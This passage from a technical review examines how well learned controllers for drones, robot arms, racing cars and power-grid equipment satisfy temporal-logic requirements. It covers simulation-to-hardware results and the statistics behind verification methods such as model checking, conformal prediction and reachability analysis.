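The benchmarks included two other drone tasks. In "unlock", the drone must wait in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second within two seconds, and then return home. In "pillar pull", it must knock out any two of five pillars without upsetting the plate and block on top. In ping-pong, the drone or arm must send an incoming ball into a target. The table shows the mean percentage of successful episodes over six training runs, with 1,000 starting conditions each. An episode counted as successful if its exact robustness was positive.

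| Task | 64 policies | One policy | Best of three standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, unlock | 87.67 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Drone, random cue | 71.93 | 68.63 | 74.33 |
| Drone, ping-pong | 11.30 | 4.03 | 0 |
| Drone, pillar pull | 5.35 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Arm, random cue | 99.98 | 93.22 | 96.72 |
| Arm, ping-pong | 35.78 | 7.78 | 6.70 |

The new method had the highest mean in five of six tasks. The standard methods learned from step-by-step rewards that a coding agent had helped design, so better rewards might have narrowed the gap. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the rewards more directly by keeping the population of 64 but replacing robustness with the step-by-step rewards. Success fell from 87.67% to 45.17% in unlock and from 11.30% to zero in drone ping-pong, but only from 71.93% to 66.07% with the random cue.

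The 64 policies did better than one, but the comparison doesn't show how much the sharing and pushing apart contributed. Each policy received the same amount of training, so the population had 64 times as much simulated experience and 64 candidates to choose from.

#### Sixty flights per task

For the real flights, Zheng and colleagues trained new policies with the real scene's layout and a model of the drone's brushless motors. For ping-pong, they added a protective cage to the drone and changed the success test. The benchmark counted any entry into the target volume, but a real box is open only at the top, so the new test required the ball to enter from above. The last row of the first table covers this kind of mismatch between a simulator's rule and the outcome the rule is meant to represent.

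The random-cue policy succeeded in 37 of 60 flights, or 61.67%. The benchmark figure of 71.93% isn't directly comparable because it comes from different policies in a different simulated setting. The team doesn't report how often the retrained policy succeeded in simulation, so the gap between simulation and real flight is unknown for this task. With only 60 flights, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 73%.

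For ping-pong, they report results from both sides.

| Event | Simulation | Hardware, 60 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Drone touches the ball | 25% | 33.33% (20 flights) |
| Valid strike | 3.91% | 6.67% (4 flights) |
| Full success | 0.78% | 1.67% (1 flight) |

In a second flight, the ball also reached the target, but the drone crashed after contact. The simulated percentages match 32, 5 and 1 out of 128 runs. With numbers this small, the higher contact rate on hardware could easily be due to chance.

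Zheng and colleagues see a gap between transferring parts of a behaviour and completing the whole task. Going by their figures, a simpler explanation for the single success is that the retrained policy almost never succeeded in simulation either. They say less predictable contacts and the stricter target had already reduced its simulated success rate considerably. They call for better handling of contact errors and better domain randomization. The method also needs a simulator that is differentiable and accurate, but the soft contacts that make it differentiable are a simplification.

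### The same formula in simulation and on hardware

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often a learned controller satisfies the same formula in simulation and on a real machine. The F1TENTH car controller trained with a hierarchical reward and the UR5e arm controller trained with an automaton both ran on hardware, but neither study reports how many hardware runs were made.

*Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) used a real TurtleBot3 in a 3 m by 3 m area. Reinforcement learning produced policies for short movements, such as turning on the spot, and a planner combined them to satisfy an STL formula. The robot satisfied the formula from different starting positions, but the paper supports this only with example trajectories.

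*Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measures satisfaction rate and average robustness in 30 simulated scenarios and includes an experiment with a physical quadrotor. Its program builds the controller from a model instead of learning it, so the result provides little evidence about whether trained policies transfer.

The ping-pong test is the only one of these that gives success rates for a learned controller both in simulation and on the machine. It had one full success in 60 flights, too few to show whether satisfaction of the whole formula carries over from simulation to the machine. A more informative test would take a policy that usually succeeds in simulation, such as the one for the random cue, and count its successes in both settings from the same starting positions.

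## Power grids and converters

Nearly all the evidence on learned grid controllers comes from simulation. Grid operators can't run an experimental controller repeatedly to find out how often it fails, as researchers can by flying a small drone 60 times, because a single failure could black out a city.

### What grid controllers regulate

Alternating current completes 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. This frequency falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani, 2025) describes the British rules, which set legal limits of 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. After a sudden loss of generation, extra power must arrive within 10 seconds and last for 20 seconds, and a slower reserve must start within 30 seconds.

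Voltage varies across a power grid. Engineers measure it at junctions called buses and express it "per unit", as a fraction of its normal value. A short circuit pulls down the voltage nearby, and it may recover slowly even after the fault clears. If nothing else works, the operator sheds load, which means disconnecting some customers. Controllers also manage equipment connected to the grid, such as batteries, which must not run empty or overcharge.

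Grid rules specify both a level and a duration because equipment can tolerate a short disturbance but not a long one, and because disconnecting at every dip would be harmful. Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers*, describe a 2024 incident in Virginia in which a fault on one line caused about 1,500 MW of data centres to disconnect at once. A similar event in July 2026 involved about 3,000 MW.

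A draft criterion from WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, applies once the voltage has first recovered above 80% of its pre-fault value. From then on, the voltage may not stay below 70% for more than 30 cycles (half a second) or below 80% for more than two seconds. In STL, with V as a fraction of the pre-fault voltage, this is

always (V < 0.7 → eventually[0,0.5] V ≥ 0.7) and always (V < 0.8 → eventually[0,2] V ≥ 0.8).

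### Two readings of a voltage rule

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, use a stricter rule. After a fault clears, the voltage must return to at least 0.8 within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. "Return to" could mean reaching each level once:

eventually[0,0.33] V ≥ 0.8 and eventually[0,0.5] V ≥ 0.9 and eventually[0,1.5] V ≥ 0.95.

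It could also mean staying above each level from its deadline on. For a two-second recording, that is

always[0.33,2] V ≥ 0.8 and always[0.5,2] V ≥ 0.9 and always[1.5,2] V ≥ 0.95.

Here is an invented recording on which the two formulas disagree.

| Seconds after the fault clears | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage (per unit) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

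The recording satisfies the "eventually" formula with robustness 0.01, the smallest of the margins 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. For the "always" formula, the margins are 0.11, 0.03 and −0.01, so the recording violates it with robustness −0.01. The last margin is negative because the voltage sags to 0.94 after the last deadline. Vu and colleagues treat the levels as limits that continue to apply, as in the "always" formula.

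Wang and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a draft rule from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. After a voltage dip, a data centre must return to 90% of its "pre-disturbance level" of power within two seconds. They added a period for which the power must stay there, so that a brief spike doesn't count as recovery. The rule also doesn't define the pre-disturbance level. They used the last reading before the fault, which could give a very different target from an average over the previous minute, because a data centre training AI models can change its power draw greatly within seconds.

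Writing a formula can also introduce errors. Monir and colleagues want to limit how fast the frequency changes after a large loss of generation, but their printed formula limits only how much the frequency can rise per step. The frequency falls after such a loss, so even a very fast fall would satisfy this part of the formula.

### What engineers don't know about a grid

A robot's designer may not know how its wheels will grip the floor. The basic physics of a grid is much better understood. For a generator, a simplified version is

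2H × (rate of change of frequency) = normal frequency × (power supplied − power drawn),

where power is a fraction of the generator's rating and H measures the inertia of its rotating parts. Zhang, Olama and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Distributed Energy Resources in Microgrids with Temporal Logic Specifications*, simulated a microgrid, a small local grid, with one diesel generator and two wind turbines. With their values, H is 4 seconds and a sudden extra load of 0.7 MW is 14% of the generator's rating. On a 60 Hz grid, the frequency would start to fall at 60 × 0.14 / 8, or about 1.05 Hz per second. With half the inertia, it would fall twice as fast. Renewable sources have reduced the inertia of many grids, so controllers have less time to respond.

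The main uncertainty is what people connect to the grid and when they use it. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trains its policy on random load changes whose size and frequency the researchers chose by trial, because they had no representative real data. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on their software. Nestor, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Data-driven Communication and Control Design for Distributed Frequency Regulation with Black-box Inverters* that engineers often have only black-box models of inverters, which reproduce their behaviour without revealing their internal settings. Similarly, according to Wang and colleagues, grid operators cannot see the protection settings of data centres. The network also changes as operators connect and disconnect lines.

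A simulator with the right equations can still be wrong about the next fault. Monir and colleagues therefore calculate the largest disturbance a grid can take before it violates the temporal-logic formula for its frequency. They treat lost generators, disconnected loads and fluctuating wind and solar power as disturbances of limited size. The operator still has to judge whether real disturbances will stay within the calculated limit.

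### Rules that hold between samples

The rules apply at every moment, but a digital controller takes readings only at intervals. *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2023) shows how to write an LTL formula about the readings that, if satisfied, guarantees that a rule holds in continuous time.

Their main rule is that no power line may stay overloaded for more than κ minutes, since an overloaded line heats up:

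always (overloaded → eventually[0,κ] not overloaded).

The controller takes a reading every Δ minutes, where Δ is less than κ. Let m be κ/Δ rounded down. The stricter formula requires that whenever a reading shows an overload on the line, at least one of the next m − 1 readings must show none.

In the case study, κ is 10 minutes and Δ is 5, so m is 2 and the next reading after one that shows an overload must be clear. If the readings at minutes 0 and 10 are clear and the one at minute 5 shows an overload, the overload began after minute 0 and ended before minute 10, so it lasted less than 10 minutes. A more obvious translation, which allows two further readings because two readings take 10 minutes, would let an overload last almost 15 minutes, from just after minute 0 to just before minute 15.

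The stricter formula also rejects some acceptable behaviour, such as an overload from minute 4 to minute 11, which lasts only seven minutes but appears in the readings at minutes 5 and 10. Neither formula fully captures heating, because a line that is overloaded for nine minutes, clear for a few seconds and then overloaded for nine more can satisfy both.

Cheng and colleagues use the same formula, "always no blackout", both in continuous time and at the readings. This works only if every blackout lasts longer than the time between readings, which they assume. Otherwise, a three-minute outage could fall between two readings and go unnoticed.

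The study then tested a reinforcement-learning controller that prevents overloads by switching lines in a simulated grid. Statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs, put the controller's probability of satisfying the stricter formula at about 89%. If the model is right, the probability of satisfying the original rule is at least as high. The remaining 11% may include harmless cases like the seven-minute overload. The controller had no action filter, and the study reports no comparison with another controller.

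If a quantity changes gradually, a safety margin at the samples can instead ensure that it stays within its limits between them. If it changes by at most L per second and the controller samples it every d seconds, every moment is within d/2 seconds of a sample. The quantity can't differ from its value at that sample by more than L × d/2, so a margin of that size is enough. In the microgrid above, suppose the frequency never changes faster than 1.05 Hz per second and the controller samples it every 0.02 seconds. The margin is then 0.0105 Hz, so the controller must keep the frequency within 0.4895 Hz of normal at the samples to keep it within 0.5 Hz at all times. If a rule starts to apply between two samples, the margin must also hold at the last sample before it starts.

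This approach needs a reliable L. Inertia limits how fast frequency can change, but a short circuit can pull voltage down almost instantly. Cheng and colleagues' method doesn't need L, but it limits only how long an overload lasts, not how severe it gets between readings.

### Learning to shed load

Many utilities shed load with relays that disconnect customers in stages when the local voltage falls too low. The relays at different substations don't coordinate, so they can disconnect more customers than necessary. Vu and colleagues trained a policy to coordinate load shedding at three buses. It observed the share of load still connected at each bus, along with four voltages. At each step, it could shed up to 20% of a bus's load.

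The test system was the IEEE 39-bus network, a standard simulated grid with 10 generators. Training covered nine scenarios, each with a short circuit at one of three buses lasting 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. The reward penalized shed load and any voltage below the limit the recovery rule sets at that moment. The team then added a barrier penalty that grows as the voltage approaches the limit, and compared policies trained with and without it.

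| Fault of 0.15 seconds at bus 4 | Without barrier penalty | With barrier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Buses not back at 0.9 within 0.5 seconds | 7, 8 and 18 | none |
| Buses not back at 0.95 within 1.5 seconds | 8 and 18 | none |

The policy with the barrier penalty also did better after a fault at bus 7, which neither policy had encountered in training. But the only evidence is voltage curves for two faults. The study doesn't report a satisfaction rate or how much load each policy shed. If the policy with the barrier penalty disconnected many more customers, its faster recovery would be less impressive.

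Like any reward, the barrier used by Vu and colleagues can only discourage voltage violations. They argue that the voltage will almost surely never cross a limit because the penalty becomes infinite there, but their formula doesn't support this. The penalty is 1/(V − limit)², which depends on the distance from the limit and not on which side the voltage is. With a limit of 0.9, it is 10,000 at a voltage of 0.91 but only 100 at either 1.00 or 0.80. The simulator also moves in steps, so the voltage can go from 0.91 to 0.89 without ever being exactly 0.9. The limit also jumps from 0.8 to 0.9 half a second after the fault clears, so a bus at 0.85 is suddenly below it.

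*Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the policy the difference between each voltage and the level the recovery rule requires as an input.

### A shield for a voltage converter

A DC-DC converter changes one direct-current voltage into another. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) simulates an industrial converter that turns 10 volts into 15. Its controller switches between storing energy in a coil and releasing it. The controller must always keep the output between 14.5 and 15.5 volts while switching as little as possible.

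Their filter, or shield, is computed from a grid of about seven million cells, each covering a small range of the converter's possible states. A program simulates both actions from evenly spaced points in each cell and records which cells the actions lead to. It then eliminates unsafe cells in the same way as the program behind the F1TENTH car's supervisor. Building the shield took 79 minutes. Because the program tests only some points in each cell, it can miss a dangerous transition, so the shield has no formal guarantee.

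For comparison, the team trained controllers without a shield, using penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for leaving the permitted range. Across their test cases, which also included a car and an oil pump, larger penalties reduced violations but didn't guarantee safety. As with the simulated ships, controllers trained with the shield performed better than those given it only after training.

To test the shield itself, the team had it correct a controller that chose actions at random. There were no violations in a million episodes, so with 99% confidence at least 99.9995% of episodes are safe. Because a converter acts so fast, even this bound could allow frequent violations. The team measured performance over periods of 120 microseconds, and if the test episodes were equally short, the bound would allow one violation every 24 seconds on average. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that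 would take many more episodes or a proof.

*Uppaal Coshy*, a later tool by Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), automates this process and compresses the finished shield into a decision tree, which takes much less memory than a list of cells. Both papers' methods still need an accurate model of the converter, and the 2023 tests involved no hardware.

### Batteries, overloads and frequency

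Recent studies of learned grid control usually express limits as costs or permitted ranges instead of temporal-logic formulas. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulated benchmark, includes a task with batteries, solar panels and flexible loads in which the voltage should stay between 0.94 and 1.06. Under normal conditions, every method kept violations at or near zero. The table gives the average number of steps with a violation per episode when demand was unusually high.

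| Controller | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|
| Standard learning algorithm (IPPO) | 0.23 |
| Droop control, a fixed rule that responds in proportion to the voltage error | 0.33 |
| IPPO with a penalty that adapts to violations | 0.83 |
| No control | 0.93 |

The standard algorithm was only slightly better than the fixed rule, and the version designed to respect limits was hardly better than no control. These counts also don't show how long each violation lasted, which checking a rule with a deadline would require.

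*RL2Grid* (2025), another benchmark, adds up line overloads over an episode and requires the total to stay below a threshold. One 12-minute overload can add as much to the total as six two-minute ones, although only the 12-minute overload breaks a rule that limits each overload to 10 minutes. For batteries, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a shield that replaces any action that would fully charge or empty the battery.

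*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a temporal formula. It adds the remaining time to the state and gives a reward of 1 only if the system reaches the end of the period without leaving the safe region. The expected return is then exactly the probability of satisfying "always safe" for that period. The paper uses learning mainly for analysis, to estimate how safe a grid can be.

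*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) trains a neural network by imitation, not trial and error, to control a microgrid's frequency. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) uses no learning. Each inverter adjusts its power to keep the frequency within limits throughout a disturbance, using only its own frequency measurement. Ordinary frequency control returns the frequency to normal after a disturbance but doesn't guarantee that it stays within limits in the meantime.

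### What learning adds

Controllers can also meet temporal-logic requirements without learning. Zhang and colleagues required the frequency of a microgrid to stay within 0.5 Hz of normal. Whenever it was off by 0.45 Hz or more, it had to return to within 0.45 Hz in one second and stay there. They used an optimization program to calculate in advance when each wind turbine should supply extra power after a sudden 0.7 MW increase in load.

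The program used a simplified model that described each turbine with a single variable. Its schedule satisfied the formula in that model but violated it in a detailed simulation. Zhang and colleagues then tightened the 0.45 Hz limit by 0.015 Hz, and the new schedule satisfied the original formula in the detailed simulation too. They chose this margin for one disturbance, so a different disturbance might need a larger margin.

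A follow-up, *Hardware-in-the-loop Testing of Signal Temporal Logic Frequency Control in a Microgrid* (2020), tested this kind of controller on a 24-volt laboratory microgrid. The measured frequency closely matched the simulated frequency and satisfied the formula. None of the reinforcement-learning studies above reports a comparable hardware test.

Optimization can also show that a task is impossible. Wang and colleagues expressed the ERCOT rule as three requirements: the data centre must stay connected during a dip, keep drawing a minimum amount of power, and recover in time. For a simulated 200 MW data centre with eight 25 MVA power converters, they used optimization to prove that no controller could meet the rule in the worst case they considered. When the grid voltage fell to 0.63, supporting the internal voltage used so much of the converters' capacity that the data centre could draw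 only 92 MW, 34 MW less than required. Raising each converter's capacity to 38 MVA solved the problem. A failed training run would not have shown that the task was impossible, because the learning algorithm could have been at fault.

They also tested an older controller that balances voltage errors against control effort, on a version of the data centre with 40 MVA converters. With a high weight on effort, the data centre disconnected as soon as the fault began. With a medium weight, it disconnected a third of a second later, and with a very low weight it stayed connected. Meeting the rule depended on a hand-picked weight, as it can with a weighted reward.

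Learning is most likely to help when a grid is too complex for an optimization program or when engineers can't identify the worst disturbance in advance. Zhang and colleagues designed their schedule for a single disturbance, while the load-shedding policy of Vu and colleagues responded to measured voltages and handled a fault it hadn't been trained on. But none of these studies compares a learned policy with an optimization-based controller on the same grid and formula, so they don't show whether learning has an advantage or how large it is.

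## Checking that a finished controller meets its requirement

After training, the policy stops changing, so an engineer can test it as often as time and equipment allow. The table lists the main methods, roughly from those that support weaker conclusions to those that support stronger ones. Runtime monitoring is listed last, outside this order, because it checks only the run in progress.

| Method | What it needs | What a good result supports |
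|---|---|---|
| Falsification | a simulator and a score for each run | a determined search found no violation |
| Counting rollouts | independent runs under stated conditions | an estimated satisfaction rate with an interval |
| Statistical model checking | a simulator, plus an error level and a confidence chosen in advance | in that simulator, violations are rarer than the chosen level |
| Conformal prediction | calibration runs that resemble the runs in use | a lower bound on robustness that holds with a chosen probability |
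| Reachability analysis | equations for the machine and its sensors, and the network's weights | no run from the stated starting states violates the formula, if the equations are right |
| Runtime monitoring | live signals from the machine | a verdict or warning about the current run |

### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification is a search for a run that violates the formula. A program chooses a starting state and disturbances, simulates the run and computes its robustness. It then tries variations on the runs with the lowest robustness.

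The robot that had to stop short of a wall shows why this works. Late braking and weak braking each reduced its margin, but only the two together violated the formula. A program that searches for smaller margins would soon try both faults together and find the violation. Random testing could easily miss it. If each fault independently occurs in 1% of runs, both occur in 1 run in 10,000, and 299 random runs have only about a 3% chance of including one with both.

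A single violation proves that the policy can fail in the simulator, but it doesn't show how often the policy fails. If a search finds no violations, there may still be some in cases it didn't test.

### What a count of successes proves

A policy that satisfies its formula with probability p succeeds in all n independent runs with probability pⁿ. After n straight successes, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on p is the value at which pⁿ = 0.05, because any lower p would make n straight successes less than 5% likely.

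| Runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 40 | 93% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The simulated UR5e arm succeeded in all 16 runs, which supports a success rate of at least 83% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure, or 473 with one failure. When results are mixed, a confidence interval is more informative. The drone followed a random cue in 37 of 60 flights, so the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 49% to 73%. Halving the interval's width would take about 240 flights in total.

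These calculations assume that the engineer chose the policy before the test. Suppose ten candidate policies each have a true success rate just below 99%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one of them passes is about 40%. The engineer can avoid this problem by choosing a policy using one set of runs and testing it on a fresh set.

Simulation can replace some hardware runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a small number of real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. For example, a policy might succeed in 80% of simulated runs. If its success rate is 10 percentage points lower in reality when the same trials are run both ways, the corrected estimate is 70%. The method reduced the number of hardware trials by 20% to 25%, which would cut 60 flights to between 45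 and 48. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts real outcomes.

### Why seeds and test conditions matter

The network starts with random weights and the learner explores at random, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Rollouts of a policy trained with one seed are evidence about that policy, but even a large number of them gives only one example of what the training method produces.

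Automaton Constrained Q-Learning's 60% success rate on one point-robot task came from three policies that always succeeded and two that always failed. Treating the 80 rollouts as independent would give an interval of 49% to 70%, which contains none of the five policies' success rates. Even if all five policies had succeeded, that would support only the claim that at least 55% of training runs succeed.

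The satisfaction rate also depends on the test distribution, meaning how the tester draws starting states, tasks and disturbances. Suppose a robot always succeeds from nine areas of a room and always fails from the tenth. Its rate is 90% if the tester starts equally many runs in each area, 50% if half the runs start in the tenth, and 100% if none do. The tester should choose the distribution before seeing any results and use it for every policy in a comparison.

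### Statistical model checking during training

Statistical model checking samples runs until a stopping rule is met. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) built it into training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. Their tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadcopter to a target, both with limits on position, speed and angle. They required 99% confidence that the chance of a violation was at most 1%, which takes 459 random scenarios without a failure.

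The method starts with a small region of initial states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe under a simplified model. It trains a network on scenarios from this region and tests the network on new ones. If the network fails any, the method adds those scenarios to the training set, trains the network further, and restarts the test from zero. When the network passes, the method enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process until it can't extend the region in any direction.

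The final region was 6.14 times as large as the original for the cart, which has four state variables, and 224 times as large for the quadcopter, which has twelve. If these are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximize, both are equivalent to stretching the region by about 57% in every direction.

The table gives the estimated percentage of scenarios with a violation. The other four policies used SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

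| Policy | Cart, original region | Cart, enlarged region | Quadcopter, original region | Quadcopter, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified during training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with a stability-based reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with adaptive penalties for violations | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC correcting a linear controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

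A zero here means the test found no violations, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 1%. The original region gives the fairer comparison because the program enlarged the region around its own policy. All four SAC policies had converged to similar average returns, so their learning curves did not show these differences.

Curcio and colleagues then ran verified policies on a real cart and quadcopter. One version had trained with noise in its observations and actions, and the other without. Both had passed the statistical test with no violations, so the test could not distinguish them. Without added disturbances, the noise-trained policy settled the cart in 58 to 85 control steps, or under two seconds, while the other took 699 to 941 steps.

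Passing verification on a small region also did little to prepare a policy for deployment. The cart policy verified on the original region without noise training failed to stabilize the cart. Neither version of the quadcopter policy from that stage completed its course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues propose using the size of the verified region to measure readiness. This is plausible, but two machines are little evidence for a general rule. The hardware results are mainly tracking errors and settling times, so they don't show how often the controllers met their requirements.

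### Measuring the gap before counting

A test can also account for the simulator's measured error, as in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. The researchers used two robots, one wheeled and one four-legged. They sent each robot to random positions, gave it random commands, and compared its movement with the prediction of a very simple model. They used the largest difference as the bound on the simulator's error.

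| | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one step | 0.033 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Measured steps | 600 | 100 |
| Share of steps within the bound, with 95% confidence | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
| Successful real test runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| 95% lower bound from those runs alone | 93% | 74% |

The wheeled robot's bound was 0.198, which combines position in metres with heading in radians. The robot travels less than a centimetre in one step, so most of the bound is probably heading error.

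The team then added random disturbances up to the bound to every simulated step and tested controllers on random obstacle courses. The wheeled robot had to get past ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots. A controller passed if the tests showed, with 95% confidence, that it had at least a 99% chance of success, which is the standard met by 299 runs without a failure. The paper gives the number of test runs as 300 in one place and 500 in another. The team tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before choosing one, which raises the concern that the same runs were used for choosing and testing. The results of another 20,000 simulated runs agreed with the 99% bound, which largely removes this concern.

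The 99% applies to the simulation with added disturbances. A simulated task could last 200 steps. If each real step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound and the errors are independent, all 200 steps stay within it only about 37% of the time. For the four-legged robot, with a 3% chance per step, the figure is about 0.2%. Exceeding the bound need not cause a crash, but the simulated result then no longer applies to the run. The strongest evidence about the real robots is therefore their 40 and 10 successful runs.

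Later work replaced the single bound with one that depends on the state and the action. The controller that Sangeerth and colleagues designed this way had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position, while the earlier method from *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) had 44.

The theorem gives a 95.95% guarantee, but only for the average trajectory. The average path can run down the middle of a corridor even when individual runs hit the walls. Counting collisions directly supports a stronger claim, that at least 99.7% of individual runs from that starting position avoid a collision in that simulator. However, the theorem isn't limited to one starting position.

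### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to bound a new one. Suppose a program predicts the robustness of a drone's flight from the first part of the flight. The engineer collects 500 calibration flights and records how much the program overestimated the final robustness of each. If a new flight comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than the 401st smallest calibration error with a probability of at least 401/501, or 80%. Subtracting that calibration error from the new prediction gives a lower bound on the flight's robustness that holds 80% of the time. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

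It assumes that the new flight resembles the old ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, relax this assumption to allow a limited change in conditions, called a distribution shift. They measure the shift by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a shift of 0.172, an event must have a probability of 97.2% under the calibration conditions to guarantee a probability of 80% in use. After a small correction for the number of flights, the engineer must use the 487th smallest error instead of the 401st.

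Suppose the 401st error is 2 m, the 487th is 5 m and the predicted robustness is 4 m. The ordinary bound is 4 − 2 = 2 m, so the flight seems safe. The bound that allows for the shift is 4 − 5 = −1 m, so with it the method can't establish whether the flight is safe.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with a simulated swarm of five drones flying past 14 obstacles. One drone had to stay above a minimum height, avoid the obstacles throughout and reach the far side within 120 time steps. The program observed the first 50 steps and predicted the rest. The reference speed was 6 in the calibration flights and 5.9 in the test flights. The team repeated the experiment 50 times, each with 500 calibration flights and 100 test flights, and aimed for bounds that held 80% of the time. The ordinary bounds missed this target, while the corrected ones held more than 80% of the time on average.

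Even a speed change of under 2% produced an estimated shift of 0.172. If the shift is at least as large as the permitted failure probability, the only valid bound is minus infinity. An engineer who wants 95% certainty permits a failure probability of only 0.05, so the method gives no useful bound here, however many calibration flights there are.

The size of the shift is also hard to know in advance. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing calibration flights with 500 flights under the changed conditions, which was reasonable for validating the method. But an engineer who had 500 such flights could calibrate on them directly. An engineer with only a few could instead give more weight to calibration runs that resemble them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use such weights when learning STL formulas from recorded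 trajectories. Calculating the weights requires estimating how much more or less common each kind of trajectory has become.

The 80% is also a rate over all flights, not over those the method judges safe. If the bound is positive for 40 of 100 flights, all 20 permitted errors could be among those 40, so half of the flights judged safe could violate the formula.

### Reachability analysis and the racing car

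Reachability analysis follows all possible runs at once. It starts with a set of positions, then computes every sensor reading they could produce, every command the network could give in response, and every possible next position. It repeats these steps until the time limit. Each computed set contains all the possible values, plus some that aren't possible. If no set touches the forbidden region, no run can reach it. If one does, a run may really enter the region, or the overlap may come only from the extra values.

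Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, used this method on an F1TENTH racing car and then drove the real car at up to 2.4 m/s along corridors with right-angled turns. The network steered using only LiDAR distances. The car was required to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip across the corridor.

The team trained 12 networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Each network took 21 laser distance measurements as input and had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The verification tool, Verisig, had to divide the 20 cm into pieces at most 0.5 cm wide to keep the computed sets from growing too large. Checking a 0.5 cm piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. Verisig verified seven networks, ran out of time on four and crashed on one.

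The network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time. The LiDAR model was harder, because a ray near a corner could hit either of two walls and the tool had to follow both cases. With the tools available in 2019, one network passed on 98 of 100 pieces when the model used 41 rays, and the other two pieces were unfinished after 24 hours. No network passed with 61 rays, and the car's real scan has 1,081 rays.

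Each of the 12 networks then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces in the corridor covered, and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. The table shows the results added up in two ways.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
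| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 (92%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 (90%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |

Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered, but networks that had not passed verification were just as safe in that setting. When the surfaces were uncovered, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of safety than verification. Two verified DDPG networks were safe in only 2 of 20 runs.

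The cause was the sensor model used in the proof, in which every LiDAR ray returned the correct distance. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the LiDAR reading shows no obstacle in that direction. Simulations with five missing rays near the turn reproduced the pattern: two DDPG networks were safe in 24% and 51% of runs, and two TD3 networks in 75% and 83%. The team could not train a network that handled the missing rays, even after identifying the fault.

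### Monitoring the controller while it runs

A runtime monitor evaluates the formula on live signals. It doesn't need a model of the machine, but an ordinary monitor reports a collision only when it is too late to prevent it.

A predictive monitor gives earlier warning by estimating how the run will end, as the drone-swarm program did. Speed matters, and the most direct of Zhao and colleagues' methods took about 0.05 seconds per flight with five drones. A version that also identifies which part of the formula is at risk, and when, took 3.1 seconds, or 0.09 seconds in a less cautious variant. A warning also has to trigger a useful response, such as a backup controller or an action filter.

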